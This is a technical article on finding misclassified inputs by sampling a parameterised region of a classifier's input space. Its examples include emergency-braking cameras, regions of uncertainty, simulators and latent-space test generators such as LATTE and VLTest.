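# Searching for misclassified inputs by sampling a region of a model's input space

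## What is being searched, and why not search every possible input?

Searching a region of a model's input space is a way to test a machine learning model that is part of a larger system. A tester uses a few numbers to describe the situations that matter to the system, has a program turn many settings of those numbers into inputs for the model, and records which inputs the model gets wrong. The usual example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which combines sensors that measure what lies ahead with a controller that applies the brakes. One of the sensors is often a camera that sends its pictures to a *classifier*. This is a program, here a neural network trained on labelled photographs, that gives each picture a label such as "car" or "no car". If the classifier labels a picture of a stationary car "no car", the brakes may come on late or not at all.

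Whether a real car's automatic brakes fail often depends on conditions that are easy to name. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road, and varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. On an unlit road with its low beams on, a Honda CR-V did not slow for a dummy in white. It slowed by 95 per cent on average with 10 lux of street light, but by only 62 per cent with 20 lux. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, the car did not slow under any lighting. Few people would have predicted either result, which is a good reason to test conditions instead of reasoning about them. The German motoring association ADAC found something similar in 2026, when all six cars it tested detected a child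 dummy in dark clothes but nearly all failed once the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school satchel.

Tests of whole cars do not show which component is at fault, though ADAC attributes the problem more to classification than to hardware. These tests are also slow. IIHS tested each car with 13 combinations of clothing, street light and headlamp setting, whereas a program that generates pictures and feeds them to the classifier alone can test thousands of combinations.

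### The size of the input space

A classifier is a function $f: X \to Y$. The *input space* $X$ is the set of all inputs the classifier can accept, and $Y$ is the set of labels, here 1 for "car" and 0 for "no car". A *misclassified input* is an $x$ in $X$ for which $f(x)$ differs from the correct label.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked the braking example through with colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels. (A cyber-physical system is a physical machine under the control of software.) Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and each value has 256 possible levels, so the number of different pictures is

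$$256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3} = 256^{1{,}800{,}000},$$

which has more than 4.3 million digits when written out. Nobody will ever test more than a vanishing fraction of them.

Besides being too numerous to search, nearly all of these pictures are static, like the screen of an untuned television, and static has no clearly correct label. Networks label it anyway. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise in small pictures with 3,072 colour values each, and adjusted the pixels step by step until a network assigned the picture to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90 per cent confidence. The resulting pictures for a class varied along roughly 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied along about 10 by the same measure. This does not give the share of all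 pictures that a network mislabels, but it indicates that an unrestricted search would mostly find confident labels on pictures that no person would recognise and no camera on a road would ever produce.

The usual alternative is a test set, a few thousand labelled photographs that the developers kept out of training. The error rate on a test set is the number of missed cars plus the number of false alarms, divided by the number of photographs. This rate is an average over the situations the photographers happened to meet, which may not include a rare combination of conditions. In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to detect cows on a simulated road. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on the pictures they had held back, but a search over the cow's position, its rotation and the strength of the red in the picture found a cluster of pictures that it misclassified.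 Most of the misclassified pictures they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

### Three numbers in place of 1.8 million

A tester can avoid searching all of $X$ by describing only the pictures of interest. Suppose these show one car on a two-lane desert highway, and three things vary: the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, every combination is a point in the unit cube $A = [0,1]^3$, which is called the *parameter space*. Dreossi and colleagues call it the abstract space, and other papers use other names.

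A *generation function* $\gamma: A \to X$ turns each point of the cube into a picture. In the highway example, $\gamma(0,0,0)$ is a dark picture with the car on the left and close by, $\gamma(1,0,0)$ shifts the car to the right, and $\gamma(1,1,1)$ is a bright picture with the car on the right and far away. The function may paste a cut-out car onto a photograph, run a simulator or call a generative model. What matters here is that a program can compute it, and that the tester knows the correct label of the result because the tester decided what to put in the picture. Writing $\ell(a)$ for that known label, the search is for members of the set

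$$\{\, a \in A : f(\gamma(a)) \neq \ell(a) \,\}.$$

Ten evenly spaced values of each quantity give $10^3 = 1000$ pictures, which a network can label in minutes. This search isn't exhaustive either, because the cube has infinitely many points. But every point lies close to one that the tester has tried, and neighbouring points give similar pictures, so the results give some evidence about how the network labels the points in between. This assumes that the network labels similar pictures alike, which is sometimes false. Dreossi and colleagues found an isolated picture that their network got wrong among a cluster that it labelled correctly. The number of pictures also grows quickly with the number of quantities, and ten values each of ten quantities would take ten billion pictures.

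Searching the small cube can only find failures among pictures that $\gamma$ can produce, which in this case means one kind of road and no rain. Every picture in the cube also contains a car, so the correct label is always 1, and the search can find missed cars but not false alarms. False alarms do happen. The trucking magazine Land Line reports in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) that truckers have complained of brakes that fire at the shadow of an overpass. To look for false alarms, a tester would need a different cube, with pictures of empty roads and shadows.

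### The procedure

The whole method comes to six steps.

1. Choose the *region of interest*, the set of system situations in which the model's errors are to be looked for. The simulated brake of Dreossi and colleagues has radar with a range of 30 metres and relies on the camera only beyond that, so a mislabelled picture of a car 10 metres away does not matter to it. They compute the region by comparing a system whose classifier is always right with one whose classifier is always wrong.
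2. Parameterise it: decide which quantities vary, over what ranges, and which generation function turns them into inputs.
3. Sample points $a$ from the parameter space, usually with a sequence that spreads them more evenly than random draws would.
4. Generate the input $x = \gamma(a)$ for each point.
5. Run the model, compare $f(x)$ with the known label, and store the point, the input and the model's output together.
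6. Map the errors back to situations of the system, and check in simulation whether the system as a whole fails there.

Steps 3 to 5 form a loop. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) presents this loop on its own as a way to examine a network without any surrounding system. The loop can stop at the first misclassified picture, after a fixed number of pictures, or once the samples cover the parameter space densely enough.

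The mapping in step 6 doesn't require anyone to estimate the car's distance from the picture, because the loop has stored the point that produced it. In the braking example, Dreossi and colleagues drew 1000 points from the cube and ran AlexNet, an image network of that period, on the resulting pictures. AlexNet tended to be right when the car was in one of the two lanes and to miss it in the middle of the road. Its errors included dark pictures (brightness 0.2) with the car near the centre (sideways position 0.5) and a distance value of 0.2, which corresponds to 40 metres in their set-up. The picture doesn't show the speed of the car carrying the camera, so one misclassified picture covers many situations, one for each speed at which that car might be travelling. Dreossi and colleagues tried 25 mph, and the simulated car hit the obstacle.

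The other distances they report fit the same scale, on which the full edge of the cube represents 200 metres. Their simulation, however, started the car at most 60 metres from the obstacle, and the camera matters only between 30 and 60 metres. That range takes up 15 per cent of the cube, so without step 1, about 850 of 1000 evenly spread pictures would show the car at a distance where the camera does not affect braking in that simulation.

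### How this differs from pixel-level adversarial examples

Most research on fooling image classifiers searches somewhere else. An *adversarial example*, in the usual sense, is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, while the network's label changes. As Salvatore and colleagues define it, the attacker takes a picture $x$ with a known label and looks for a change $\delta$ such that the network mislabels $x + \delta$ and

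$$\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon,$$

which confines the altered picture to a small ball around the original. In a common version $\epsilon$ is 8/255 and the limit applies to each colour value separately, so no value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

Although the ball spans only a small distance, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so a 1000 by 600 picture has as many as $17^{1{,}800{,}000}$ candidates. Sampling the ball evenly is hopeless, so attackers instead use the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the network's error fastest. In one network that Salvatore and colleagues examined, such an attack cut accuracy on test pictures from 94.78 per cent to zero.

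Such an attack shows that a wrong answer lies very near a particular picture, but not whether the camera would ever record that exact pattern of tiny changes without someone putting it there. It also leaves out almost everything that happens on a road. Moving the car half a lane to the left, or taking the picture at dusk, changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps and so takes the picture out of the ball. A network that withstands every attack inside the ball may therefore still miss the car.

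*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that protecting classifiers against pixel changes did not also protect them against small rotations and shifts. Even random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent. Trying every combination on a grid found far more errors than following the gradient did, because the error has many local peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient method gets stuck on them. A grid search is practical when there are only three parameters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) used 9 horizontal shifts, 9 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 2,511 versions of each picture, and found that both transformers, then a new type of image network, and the older type were susceptible.

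The parameter search has the opposite weakness. A cube with axes for position, distance and brightness contains no pixel noise, so a network could classify every point in it correctly and still be fooled by the simplest gradient attack. This matters a great deal for a system that someone may try to attack. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) accept that arbitrary pixel changes deserve study for security reasons, but argue for giving priority to changes that arise naturally in the application and to errors that make the whole system violate its requirements. That priority seems right for an emergency brake, because its engineers can do more with a finding such as "misses cars in the middle of the road in poor light" than with a pattern of invisible noise.

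### Where the method came from

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia presented the method at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in May 2017 and published a longer journal version in 2019. They came to it from formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks systems against precisely written requirements, so they studied the whole system and cared about a misclassification chiefly because it could lead to a collision. In a companion paper, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues studied the network alone. Using 1000 pictures of a Honda Civic on one country road, they found that the detector SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road towards the right, and that another detector, YOLO, had one for cars on the far left.

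Those networks and their blind spots are now of only historical interest, but the procedure is still in use with better image generators. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real driving photographs on which a system behaves correctly and uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind current image generators, to redraw one feature at a time. One of its requirements is that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Changing only the colour of that vehicle could make the system violate this requirement, and blue, green and teal did so consistently. A second model identified teal, which was not on the testers' list of colours, by examining the pictures that had caused failures.

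## How is the region of interest chosen?

Dreossi and colleagues compute the region of interest from the braking system before generating any pictures. They keep the situations in which the car avoids a collision if the classifier is always right but not if it is always wrong. In the other situations, the classifier's answers seem to make no difference, because the car either stops in time regardless or is already too close to stop. The reasoning has a gap, though, because a real classifier is wrong only some of the time.

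### Computing the region of uncertainty

A situation in the braking example consists of the car's initial speed, from 0 to 40 mph, and its initial distance from a stationary car ahead, from 0 to 60 metres. The set of all such pairs is $U$. Radar measures the distance exactly over the last 30 metres, so the classifier matters only at greater distances.

The computation also needs a requirement that a program can check. Dreossi and colleagues write theirs in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about quantities that change over time. In essence it is

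$$\varphi = G\,(\mathrm{dist}(t) > 0),$$

where $G$ means "at every moment of the run", so $\varphi$ forbids a collision. A program can also compute a *robustness value*, which measures by how much a run meets the requirement. For $\varphi$ this is the smallest distance reached during the run, $\min_t \mathrm{dist}(t)$. A value of 3 means that the car stopped 3 metres short, and a negative value means a collision.

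The region then takes three steps.

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right. Every situation in $U$ contains a car, so a line of code that always returns "car" will do. This is the *optimistic abstraction*. Simulate it across $U$, and let $U^+_\varphi$ be the set of situations in which it meets the requirement.
2. Replace the classifier with one that always returns "no car", which is the *pessimistic abstraction*. Let $U^-_\varphi$ be the set of situations in which this version meets the requirement.
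3. Remove the second set from the first:

$$U_{\mathrm{rou}} = U^+_\varphi \setminus U^-_\varphi.$$

The result is the *region of uncertainty*. The tester fixes the label in advance, so neither simulation needs a picture and the whole computation takes place in two dimensions.

Suppose a simplified brake slows the car at 4 metres per second squared from the moment the camera or the radar detects the obstacle. A car travelling at $v$ metres per second then needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 40 mph and 22.5 metres at 30 mph. Braking starts at once if the classifier is perfect, but if it is always wrong, braking starts when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres, or at once if the car is already closer.

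| Speed | Initial distance | Robustness, always right | Robustness, always wrong | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 50 m | +10 m | −10 m | Yes |
| 40 mph | 35 m | −5 m | −10 m | No, it collides either way |
| 30 mph | 50 m | +27.5 m | +7.5 m | No, it stops either way |
| 30 mph | 25 m | +2.5 m | +2.5 m | No, only the radar matters |

For this brake, the region contains only speeds above about 35 mph and covers less than 6 per cent of $U$. Dreossi and colleagues simulated a more complicated brake, which switches between safe, warning, braking and collision mitigation modes according to speed and distance. Its region extends to lower speeds and includes, for example, 25 mph at 40 metres. But at 4.88 metres, their car collides at every speed from 4 to 40 mph whatever the classifier does. Such a collision is still a fault of the system, and their algorithm reports it, but a better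 classifier would not prevent it.

They also describe a shorter version that leaves out the always-wrong simulation and uses all of $U^+_\varphi$ as the region. For the simplified brake, that region would be 78 per cent of $U$, and in most of it a wrong label seems to do no harm.

The region depends on the requirement as well as the car. If the simplified brake had to keep a gap of 5 metres, the region would start at about 32 mph instead of 35. Dreossi and colleagues use gaps of 5 metres, 2 metres and zero in different versions of the example, so a tester who reports a region should also report the requirement.

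The borders of the region are also approximate, because Breach, the falsification tool that Dreossi and colleagues use, estimates the two sets by simulating sampled situations. Overestimating $U^-_\varphi$ is worse than underestimating it, because an overestimate removes situations that belong in the region, so the search never visits them, while an underestimate only wastes some pictures on harmless situations. As an easy precaution, a tester can use the robustness value to also keep the situations in which the always-wrong version stops with only a metre or two to spare.

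### Is a classifier that is always wrong the worst case?

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues write that they expect $U^+_\varphi$ to contain $U^-_\varphi$, and that the region consists of all the environment behaviours that could lead to a system failure when the component malfunctions. Containment alone does not establish the claim about failures. A real classifier gets some frames of a video right and others wrong, so the claim holds only if a car that stays safe when the classifier is always wrong also stays safe under every mixture of right and wrong answers.

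For the simplified brake, constant error gives the lowest robustness value, because an error can only delay the braking. The same is true of any system in which turning a correct reading into a wrong one never raises the robustness value. Starting from any mixture of correct and wrong readings, one can add errors one at a time until every reading is wrong, and the value never rises along the way.

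One extra rule in the controller is enough to break this. Suppose the engineers worry that a momentary glitch will make the car brake hard, so they keep the brakes off for one second whenever two successive camera readings disagree. Consider a car travelling at 30 mph, 50 metres from the obstacle.

- If the classifier is always right, the readings never disagree. The car brakes at once and stops 27.5 metres short.
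- If the classifier is always wrong, the readings never disagree either. The radar triggers the brakes at 30 metres, and the car stops 7.5 metres short.
- If the classifier misses the obstacle at long range but recognises it from 30 metres onwards, the reading changes just as the radar picks the obstacle up. The brakes stay off for a second, during which the car travels 13.4 metres. It has 16.6 metres left, needs 22.5, and crashes.

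The car is safe under both extremes, so this situation lies outside the region of uncertainty, and a search confined to that region would miss it. The classifier that causes the crash makes fewer errors than the always-wrong one, and its errors are ordinary, since distant objects are harder to recognise than near ones. If its readings flickered at least once a second, the brakes would never come on.

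The rule is invented, but a real car's software had two comparable features. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but ignored those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Fortune (2019) reported that the system changed its classification of Herzberg several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. If the software had kept a single wrong label, such as "bicycle", it would have continued to use her earlier positions. That might not have saved her, since the software could assume that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Still, the design made changing the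 label harmful in a way that a constant error was not. Uber altered the design after the crash.

Intermittent errors are also common. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a system for detecting objects in video, uses the term "detector flicker" for cases where the detector finds an object in one frame and misses it in the next because of a change in light, motion blur or partial cover. The software around the detector can make this worse. For example, if a tracker deletes an object after one miss and requires several detections before reporting it again, one bad frame leaves the object unreported for several frames.

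Other systems do fit the assumption. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more then lead to a crash. An unbroken run of misses is the worst case for such a system, while scattered misses do little harm. A tester therefore has to check how the controller uses successive readings before trusting the pessimistic abstraction, and should be most suspicious of software that reacts to changes.

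One repair is to simulate more than two imaginary classifiers. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, defines hazards over "misperception patterns", meaning sets of drives that contain certain errors, such as missed vehicles within 20 metres. A tester could list several patterns $P$, including "always wrong", "wrong until 30 metres" and "wrong in every other frame", find the safe set $U^p_\varphi$ for each pattern $p$, and use

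$$U^+_\varphi \setminus \bigcap_{p \in P} U^p_\varphi,$$

which keeps every situation that at least one pattern makes unsafe. This would catch the crash above, though it can still miss a pattern that nobody listed. The shorter version of the method, which keeps all of $U^+_\varphi$, would also include that situation, at the price of a much larger search.

Measured errors could replace the invented patterns. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses recorded sensor readings to estimate how often the network gives each output in each state of the system, separately for each environment condition. Combining these frequencies with a model of the controller gives a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. This is more realistic than either extreme, but it treats the errors in successive frames as independent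 once the state and the condition are known. If a network misses 10 per cent of cars, such a model gives fourteen misses in a row a probability of 1 in 100 trillion, even though whatever hides a car in one frame will often hide it in the next.

### Other ways to choose a region

Computing the region requires a simulator of the whole system and a formal requirement. A tester who has neither can start with the *operational design domain*, the engineers' written statement of where and when the system may operate. According to the NTSB, the one for Uber's tests in Tempe allowed speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads but not highways, day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. To search this domain, someone must still decide how many millimetres of rain an hour count as heavy. The domain also doesn't show where a classifier's mistake would matter. The software enforced only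 some of the limits. It would not drive itself off the mapped routes, but it left the weather limits to the human operator. It would be sensible to extend a search somewhat past any limit that a person has to remember to enforce.

Engineers can also derive the operating domain from an analysis instead of choosing it beforehand. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) proposes finding the range of environmental conditions in which the system is demonstrably safe and using that range to define the domain.

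A scenario program describes a region in much more detail. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, facing along the road by default. Without defaults and constraints like this, a program that placed a dozen cars at random would produce cars facing sideways or overlapping. Programs can be as general as "a car on the road", as specific as one exact position, or somewhere between, such as "a badly parked car". A tester can therefore narrow a general program step by step, or start with a program that reproduces one known failure and make it more general.

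A Scenic program can describe an operating domain or a computed region, but writing one does not establish that errors in its scenes matter. In the braking example, half of the scenes from the line above would put the obstacle within radar range, and someone has to know that to write `Range(30, 60)` instead. A program also needs a simulator that can display its scenes. The advantage of a program over a plain set of situations is that it also specifies which situations are more likely.

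Scenic also avoids a limitation of most search tools. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues reviewed the field in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) and found that tools usually assume a box of continuous ranges, and that those based on optimisation also need the number of parameters fixed in advance. A street that may have one to five parked cars does not fit naturally into such a box. They propose treating a description of the whole environment as the input. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that accepts either a region built from boxes and finite sets or a Scenic program, and then searches for violations of a requirement on the whole system.

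In one Scenic program from *ScenicRules* (2026), Chang, Beyazit and colleagues pick a four-way junction at random from a map and give ranges for the tested car's speed and braking force, the other car's speed, and the distance at which the tested car starts to brake. They base some of their scenarios on reports of real collisions, which helps cover situations that engineers would not have thought of, but only those in which a crash has already happened.

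A requirement in ordinary language can also define a region, provided it has the form "if this, then the system shall do that". The "if" part picks out the situations, and the "shall" part determines what counts as a failure there. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) use such requirements in *RBT4DNN*. One is that a car shall not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They derived it from a Virginia law against following too closely, which drivers usually interpret as staying two to four seconds behind. They deliberately made the condition stricter than the law and the demand weaker, so that every violation would also break the law. This holds only above about 11 mph, because a slower car covers less than 10 metres in two seconds. In a queue that is just starting to move, a car could break the requirement and still obey the law.

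This approach needs a glossary of terms such as "in the same lane", but not a model of the car's motion. It also needs training pictures that a person or program has labelled with those terms, so a rare situation missing from the pictures is hard to cover. Mozumder and colleagues kept the same form of requirement in SeFaR.

### Which errors can the controller tolerate?

The remaining approach is to start from the controller and work out which perception errors it can tolerate. This suits models that output numbers, for which "always wrong" has no clear meaning. A distance estimate, for example, can be wrong by a centimetre or by 50 metres, in either direction. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes this approach by deriving the assumptions about a perception network under which the rest of the system stays safe.

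Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a *perception contract*, which assigns to each state $x$ of the system a set $M(x)$ of outputs that the perception model may give. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the system never leaves if its perception is perfect. The contract must satisfy two conditions for every $x$ in $R$:

- *Conformance*: in every environment considered, the model's actual output lies in $M(x)$.
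- *Correctness*: whichever output in $M(x)$ the controller receives, the next state is still in $R$.

A tester should therefore look for mistakes that fall outside the tolerated set, where even a small one may cause a crash. Mistakes inside the set do no harm, even when they are large, so the search should concentrate on situations in which the set is narrow.

Conformance is the weak point, because nobody can check a network's output in every environment. Experts have to name the factors that matter, such as fog or light, and the contract's limits come from data. Miao and colleagues used such data to correct the perception of a simulated cruise control as it drove. The correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe. They attribute the other 12 to errors that the learned limits did not cover.

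*Reachability analysis* considers every possible sequence of errors up to a given size. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), Lin, Pinto and Bansal studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a network that estimates its position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway pictures and chose limits that contained a given share of them. When the limits covered 99.68 per cent of the errors, no sequence of errors inside them could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds, but at 99.7 per cent some sequence could.

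The same work shows that random trials are a poor substitute for the analysis. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover driving in the dark and ran 10,000 trials with random errors from each starting state. The trials missed many states that the analysis had identified as unsafe. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the trials, so a tester who stopped when the results stopped changing would have trusted wrong estimates. Random errors probably tend to cancel out, whereas the dangerous sequences of errors push the rover the same way for several seconds.

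Reachability analysis therefore accounts for the timing of errors, which the two extreme classifiers do not. It requires equations for the system's motion, a fixed controller and a limit on the size of the errors. If the controller stores earlier readings, as the brake with the one-second wait does, those readings must be part of the state. The analysis can also overstate the risk, because the worst sequence of errors may never occur in practice. In the taxiing example, the guarantee depends on error limits measured on one set of simulated pictures, so it would not cover a new picture with a larger error.

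## How is a point in the region turned into an input for the model?

The region of interest for the emergency brake is a set of speeds and distances, but the classifier accepts only pictures. A generation function turns each point in the region into a picture. Testers have built this function in very different ways, from pasting a car onto a photograph to having an image generator add a dust storm. All of these methods produce inputs easily, but they differ in how the tester knows the correct label and in whether an error can be traced back to a situation in which the brake might fail.

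### The abstraction function

Dreossi and colleagues pair the generation function $\gamma$ with an *abstraction function* $\alpha$, which runs the other way, from a picture to its point in the parameter space:

$$\gamma: A \to \tilde{X}, \qquad \alpha: \tilde{X} \to A.$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ is the set of pictures under study, such as those of one car on one desert road. For $\alpha$ to undo $\gamma$, different points must give different pictures. If a brightness of 0 meant total darkness, for example, every position of the car would give the same black rectangle, and no function could recover the position from it.

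The search loop stores each point with its picture, so the main difficulty is relating the points to the units of the surrounding system. For example, an obstacle 40 metres away in the braking simulation corresponds to 0.2 on the cube's distance axis. Dreossi and colleagues wrote this conversion by hand, because a car added to a picture of a road has no definite distance in metres from the camera. They point out that a simulator or renderer can supply the conversion. The tester specifies a car at 40 metres, and the program draws it at that distance.

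### Pasting objects and altering photographs

The generation functions that take the least work start from photographs. Dreossi and colleagues studied detectors on a country road using *compositing*, which means pasting a cut-out object onto a background. Their tool has a library of about a dozen road backgrounds and car models. It positions the car using the sides of the road and the vanishing point, where the sides appear to meet. One parameter slides the car between the sides. Another moves it towards the vanishing point and shrinks it without changing its proportions. Others adjust the picture's brightness, contrast or colour saturation. Everything else stays fixed, including the road, the sky and the angle from which the cut-out shows the car.

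Because the tester's program places the car, the tester knows both the correct label and the exact box around the car. The tester can therefore grade a detector that reports where it found something. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, the area the reported box and the true box share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half their area score one third.

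Tracing an error back to a distance is harder, because of perspective. On a flat road, a camera at height $h$ with a focal length of $F$ pixels records a point at distance $d$ as lying $Fh/d$ pixels below the horizon. Suppose the car's nearest position is at distance $d_0$, and the program moves it a fraction $t$ of the way from there to the vanishing point. Both its gap to the horizon and its size shrink by the factor $1-t$, so its distance is

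$$d = \frac{d_0}{1-t}.$$

If $d_0$ is 10 metres, a car halfway to the vanishing point in the picture is only 20 metres away, and a car 95 per cent of the way there is 200 metres away. A tester who spaced the cars evenly in the picture, but assumed that the axis ran evenly from 0 to 200 metres, would take the car at 20 metres to be at 100. The misclassification would be real, but the tester would simulate the brake at the wrong distance. Either $\gamma$ has to place the car by this formula, or a handwritten $\alpha$ has to correct for the mismatch.

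Parametric edits are simpler still, as they change a whole existing picture by a formula. Multiplying every colour value by 0.5 darkens it, and a rotation moves each pixel around the centre by a chosen angle. The contents of the scene stay the same, and the edited picture inherits the label of the original, so this works on any labelled collection. (It has limits, of course. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9.)

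A drawback of editing photographs is that the parameters often have no counterpart in the system. Editing doesn't change the distance at which a car was photographed, and the tester knows that distance only if someone recorded it. A brightness of 0.2 doesn't correspond to a particular light level either. Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't add light from headlamps or street lights, so the result doesn't match any of the night-time conditions in which IIHS tested real cars. Such an edit can show that a classifier depends on brightness, but not at what hour or on which road this would matter.

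### Rendering the scene in a simulator

A simulator avoids the problem of units by rendering every image from a three-dimensional model of the scene. In VerifAI, the parameter space describes the simulation. Dreossi and colleagues used it to test a car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the tested car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 metres from them. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the tested car's cruising speed and reaction time. The search showed that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, which made the tested car change lanes too late and crash into it.

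VerifAI stores each failure as a row in an *error table*, with one column for each parameter. A tester can read the whole situation from the row, including speeds that no single picture shows, and run it again. In the experiment with cows on a simulated road, Dreossi and colleagues let the cow's sideways position vary by 4 metres either way, so a coordinate $a_1$ between 0 and 1 stands for a position of $8a_1 - 4$ metres. This conversion comes directly from the simulator's settings. Their third parameter, the strength of red in the picture, does not correspond to anything on the simulated road. A tester can thus combine several kinds of generation function in one cube, but may be able to trace only some of the axes back to the simulated scene.

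The label comes from the simulator's list of objects, which is exact but includes objects hidden from the camera. In a second VerifAI experiment, Dreossi and colleagues recreated a real collision in which two lanes of stopped traffic hid a turning car and an oncoming self-driving car from each other until just before the impact. If the labels came from the object list, the hidden car would count as a missed detection in every frame before it came into view. Testers therefore need a rule for how much of an object must be visible before missing it counts as an error.

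A simulator can also render only what somebody has built into it. This seriously limits a search for unexpected failures, and it is the main reason testers have turned to generative models.

### Searching the latent space of a generative model

A generative model learns from a large collection of pictures to produce similar ones. Many such models consist of two networks. The *encoder* compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its *latent vector* or code, and the *decoder* turns a code back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks until the decoded picture closely resembles the original. A tester can then change the code slightly and decode the result. This tends to alter the picture in a coherent way, such as by bending a pen stroke, whereas changing the pixels directly would scatter specks over it. The set of possible codes is the *latent space*, which here replaces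 the cube.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents a method of this kind called LATTE. Its generative model is a VQ-VAE, which has a *codebook*, a fixed set of code entries learned in training (512 in the chosen version). The decoder receives only entries from the codebook. LATTE produces a test in five steps.

1. Choose a *seed*, a picture that the tested network labels correctly, and encode it as $z_{\mathrm{seed}}$.
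2. Choose an *anchor*, a picture from a different class, and encode it as $z_{\mathrm{anchor}}$.
3. Divide the line between the two codes into ten equal steps and move $E$ steps along it:

$$z_{\mathrm{mut}} = z_{\mathrm{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\mathrm{anchor}} - z_{\mathrm{seed}}).$$

4. *Quantise* the result, which means replacing it with the nearest codebook entries.
5. Decode it into a picture and run the tested network on that picture.

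The default is $E = 3$, so a handwritten 8 with a 9 as its anchor moves three tenths of the way towards the 9. With thousands of anchors, each seed can move in thousands of directions. The reasoning is that a network's predictions tend to be least certain between classes, so a short move towards another class should often change the prediction. Quantising keeps the result close to codes that the decoder can turn into plausible pictures.

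Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with two older latent-space methods, SINVAD and Mimicry, on six networks, and LATTE found the most failures on every one. On the photograph classifier ResNet50, it found 6,284, against 5,429 for Mimicry and 815 for SINVAD. On a small digit classifier, LATTE took 8.7 seconds for 10,000 tests and Mimicry took 38.3, because LATTE makes each picture in one step while Mimicry refines it repeatedly.

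The failure counts that Duan and colleagues report are best used for comparing methods, not as failure rates. The paper describes 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds, a million in all, and defines the failure count as a total. By that definition, about 0.6 per cent of the tests on ResNet50 failed, but if the counts are averages per seed, 63 per cent did. The paper also gives two different counts for one digit classifier at the same default setting, 2,875 and over 4,300.

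A tester needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether an answer is wrong. LATTE counts an answer as wrong if the network's label for the new picture differs from its label for the seed. But the method deliberately moves pictures towards other classes. If the 8 has turned into something that most people would read as a 9, the network is right to change its answer, and LATTE still records a failure. Duan and colleagues call such cases signs of unstable decisions, not definite errors. They also used a separate vision network to measure how much the pictures had changed. The change was smaller than with the other two methods, and it grew steadily with $E$, while the number of failures levelled off at around $E = 3$ or 4. A small change by this measure is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the seed's label still fits the new picture.

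LATTE's second oracle counts a failure whenever two networks disagree about the same picture. LATTE ran 10,000 of these tests on each pair of networks. Two classifiers of house numbers, each right on about 96 per cent of ordinary test pictures, disagreed on 4,991 of the generated ones. If a picture has a single correct label, at least one of the two must be wrong. However, the networks rarely made mistakes on ordinary pictures, so their disagreement on about half of the generated ones suggests that many of those pictures had become ambiguous.

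*VLTest* (2026), two of whose three developers also worked on LATTE, addresses this weakness directly. It tests models that take a picture and a text together, and it does not treat a changed output alone as a failure. Duan, Lin and Yang also noticed that encoding and decoding a picture, even without editing it, can alter its colours or the number of objects in it. VLTest therefore passes the seed through the encoder and decoder first, keeps it only if the tested model still answers correctly, and compares every edited picture with this reconstructed version. Before VLTest reports a failure, a separate model checks whether the original answer still applies. This check confirmed 81.7 per cent of the candidates. LATTE compares with the network's answer on the untouched seed, so it can count damage from the reconstruction alone as a fault.

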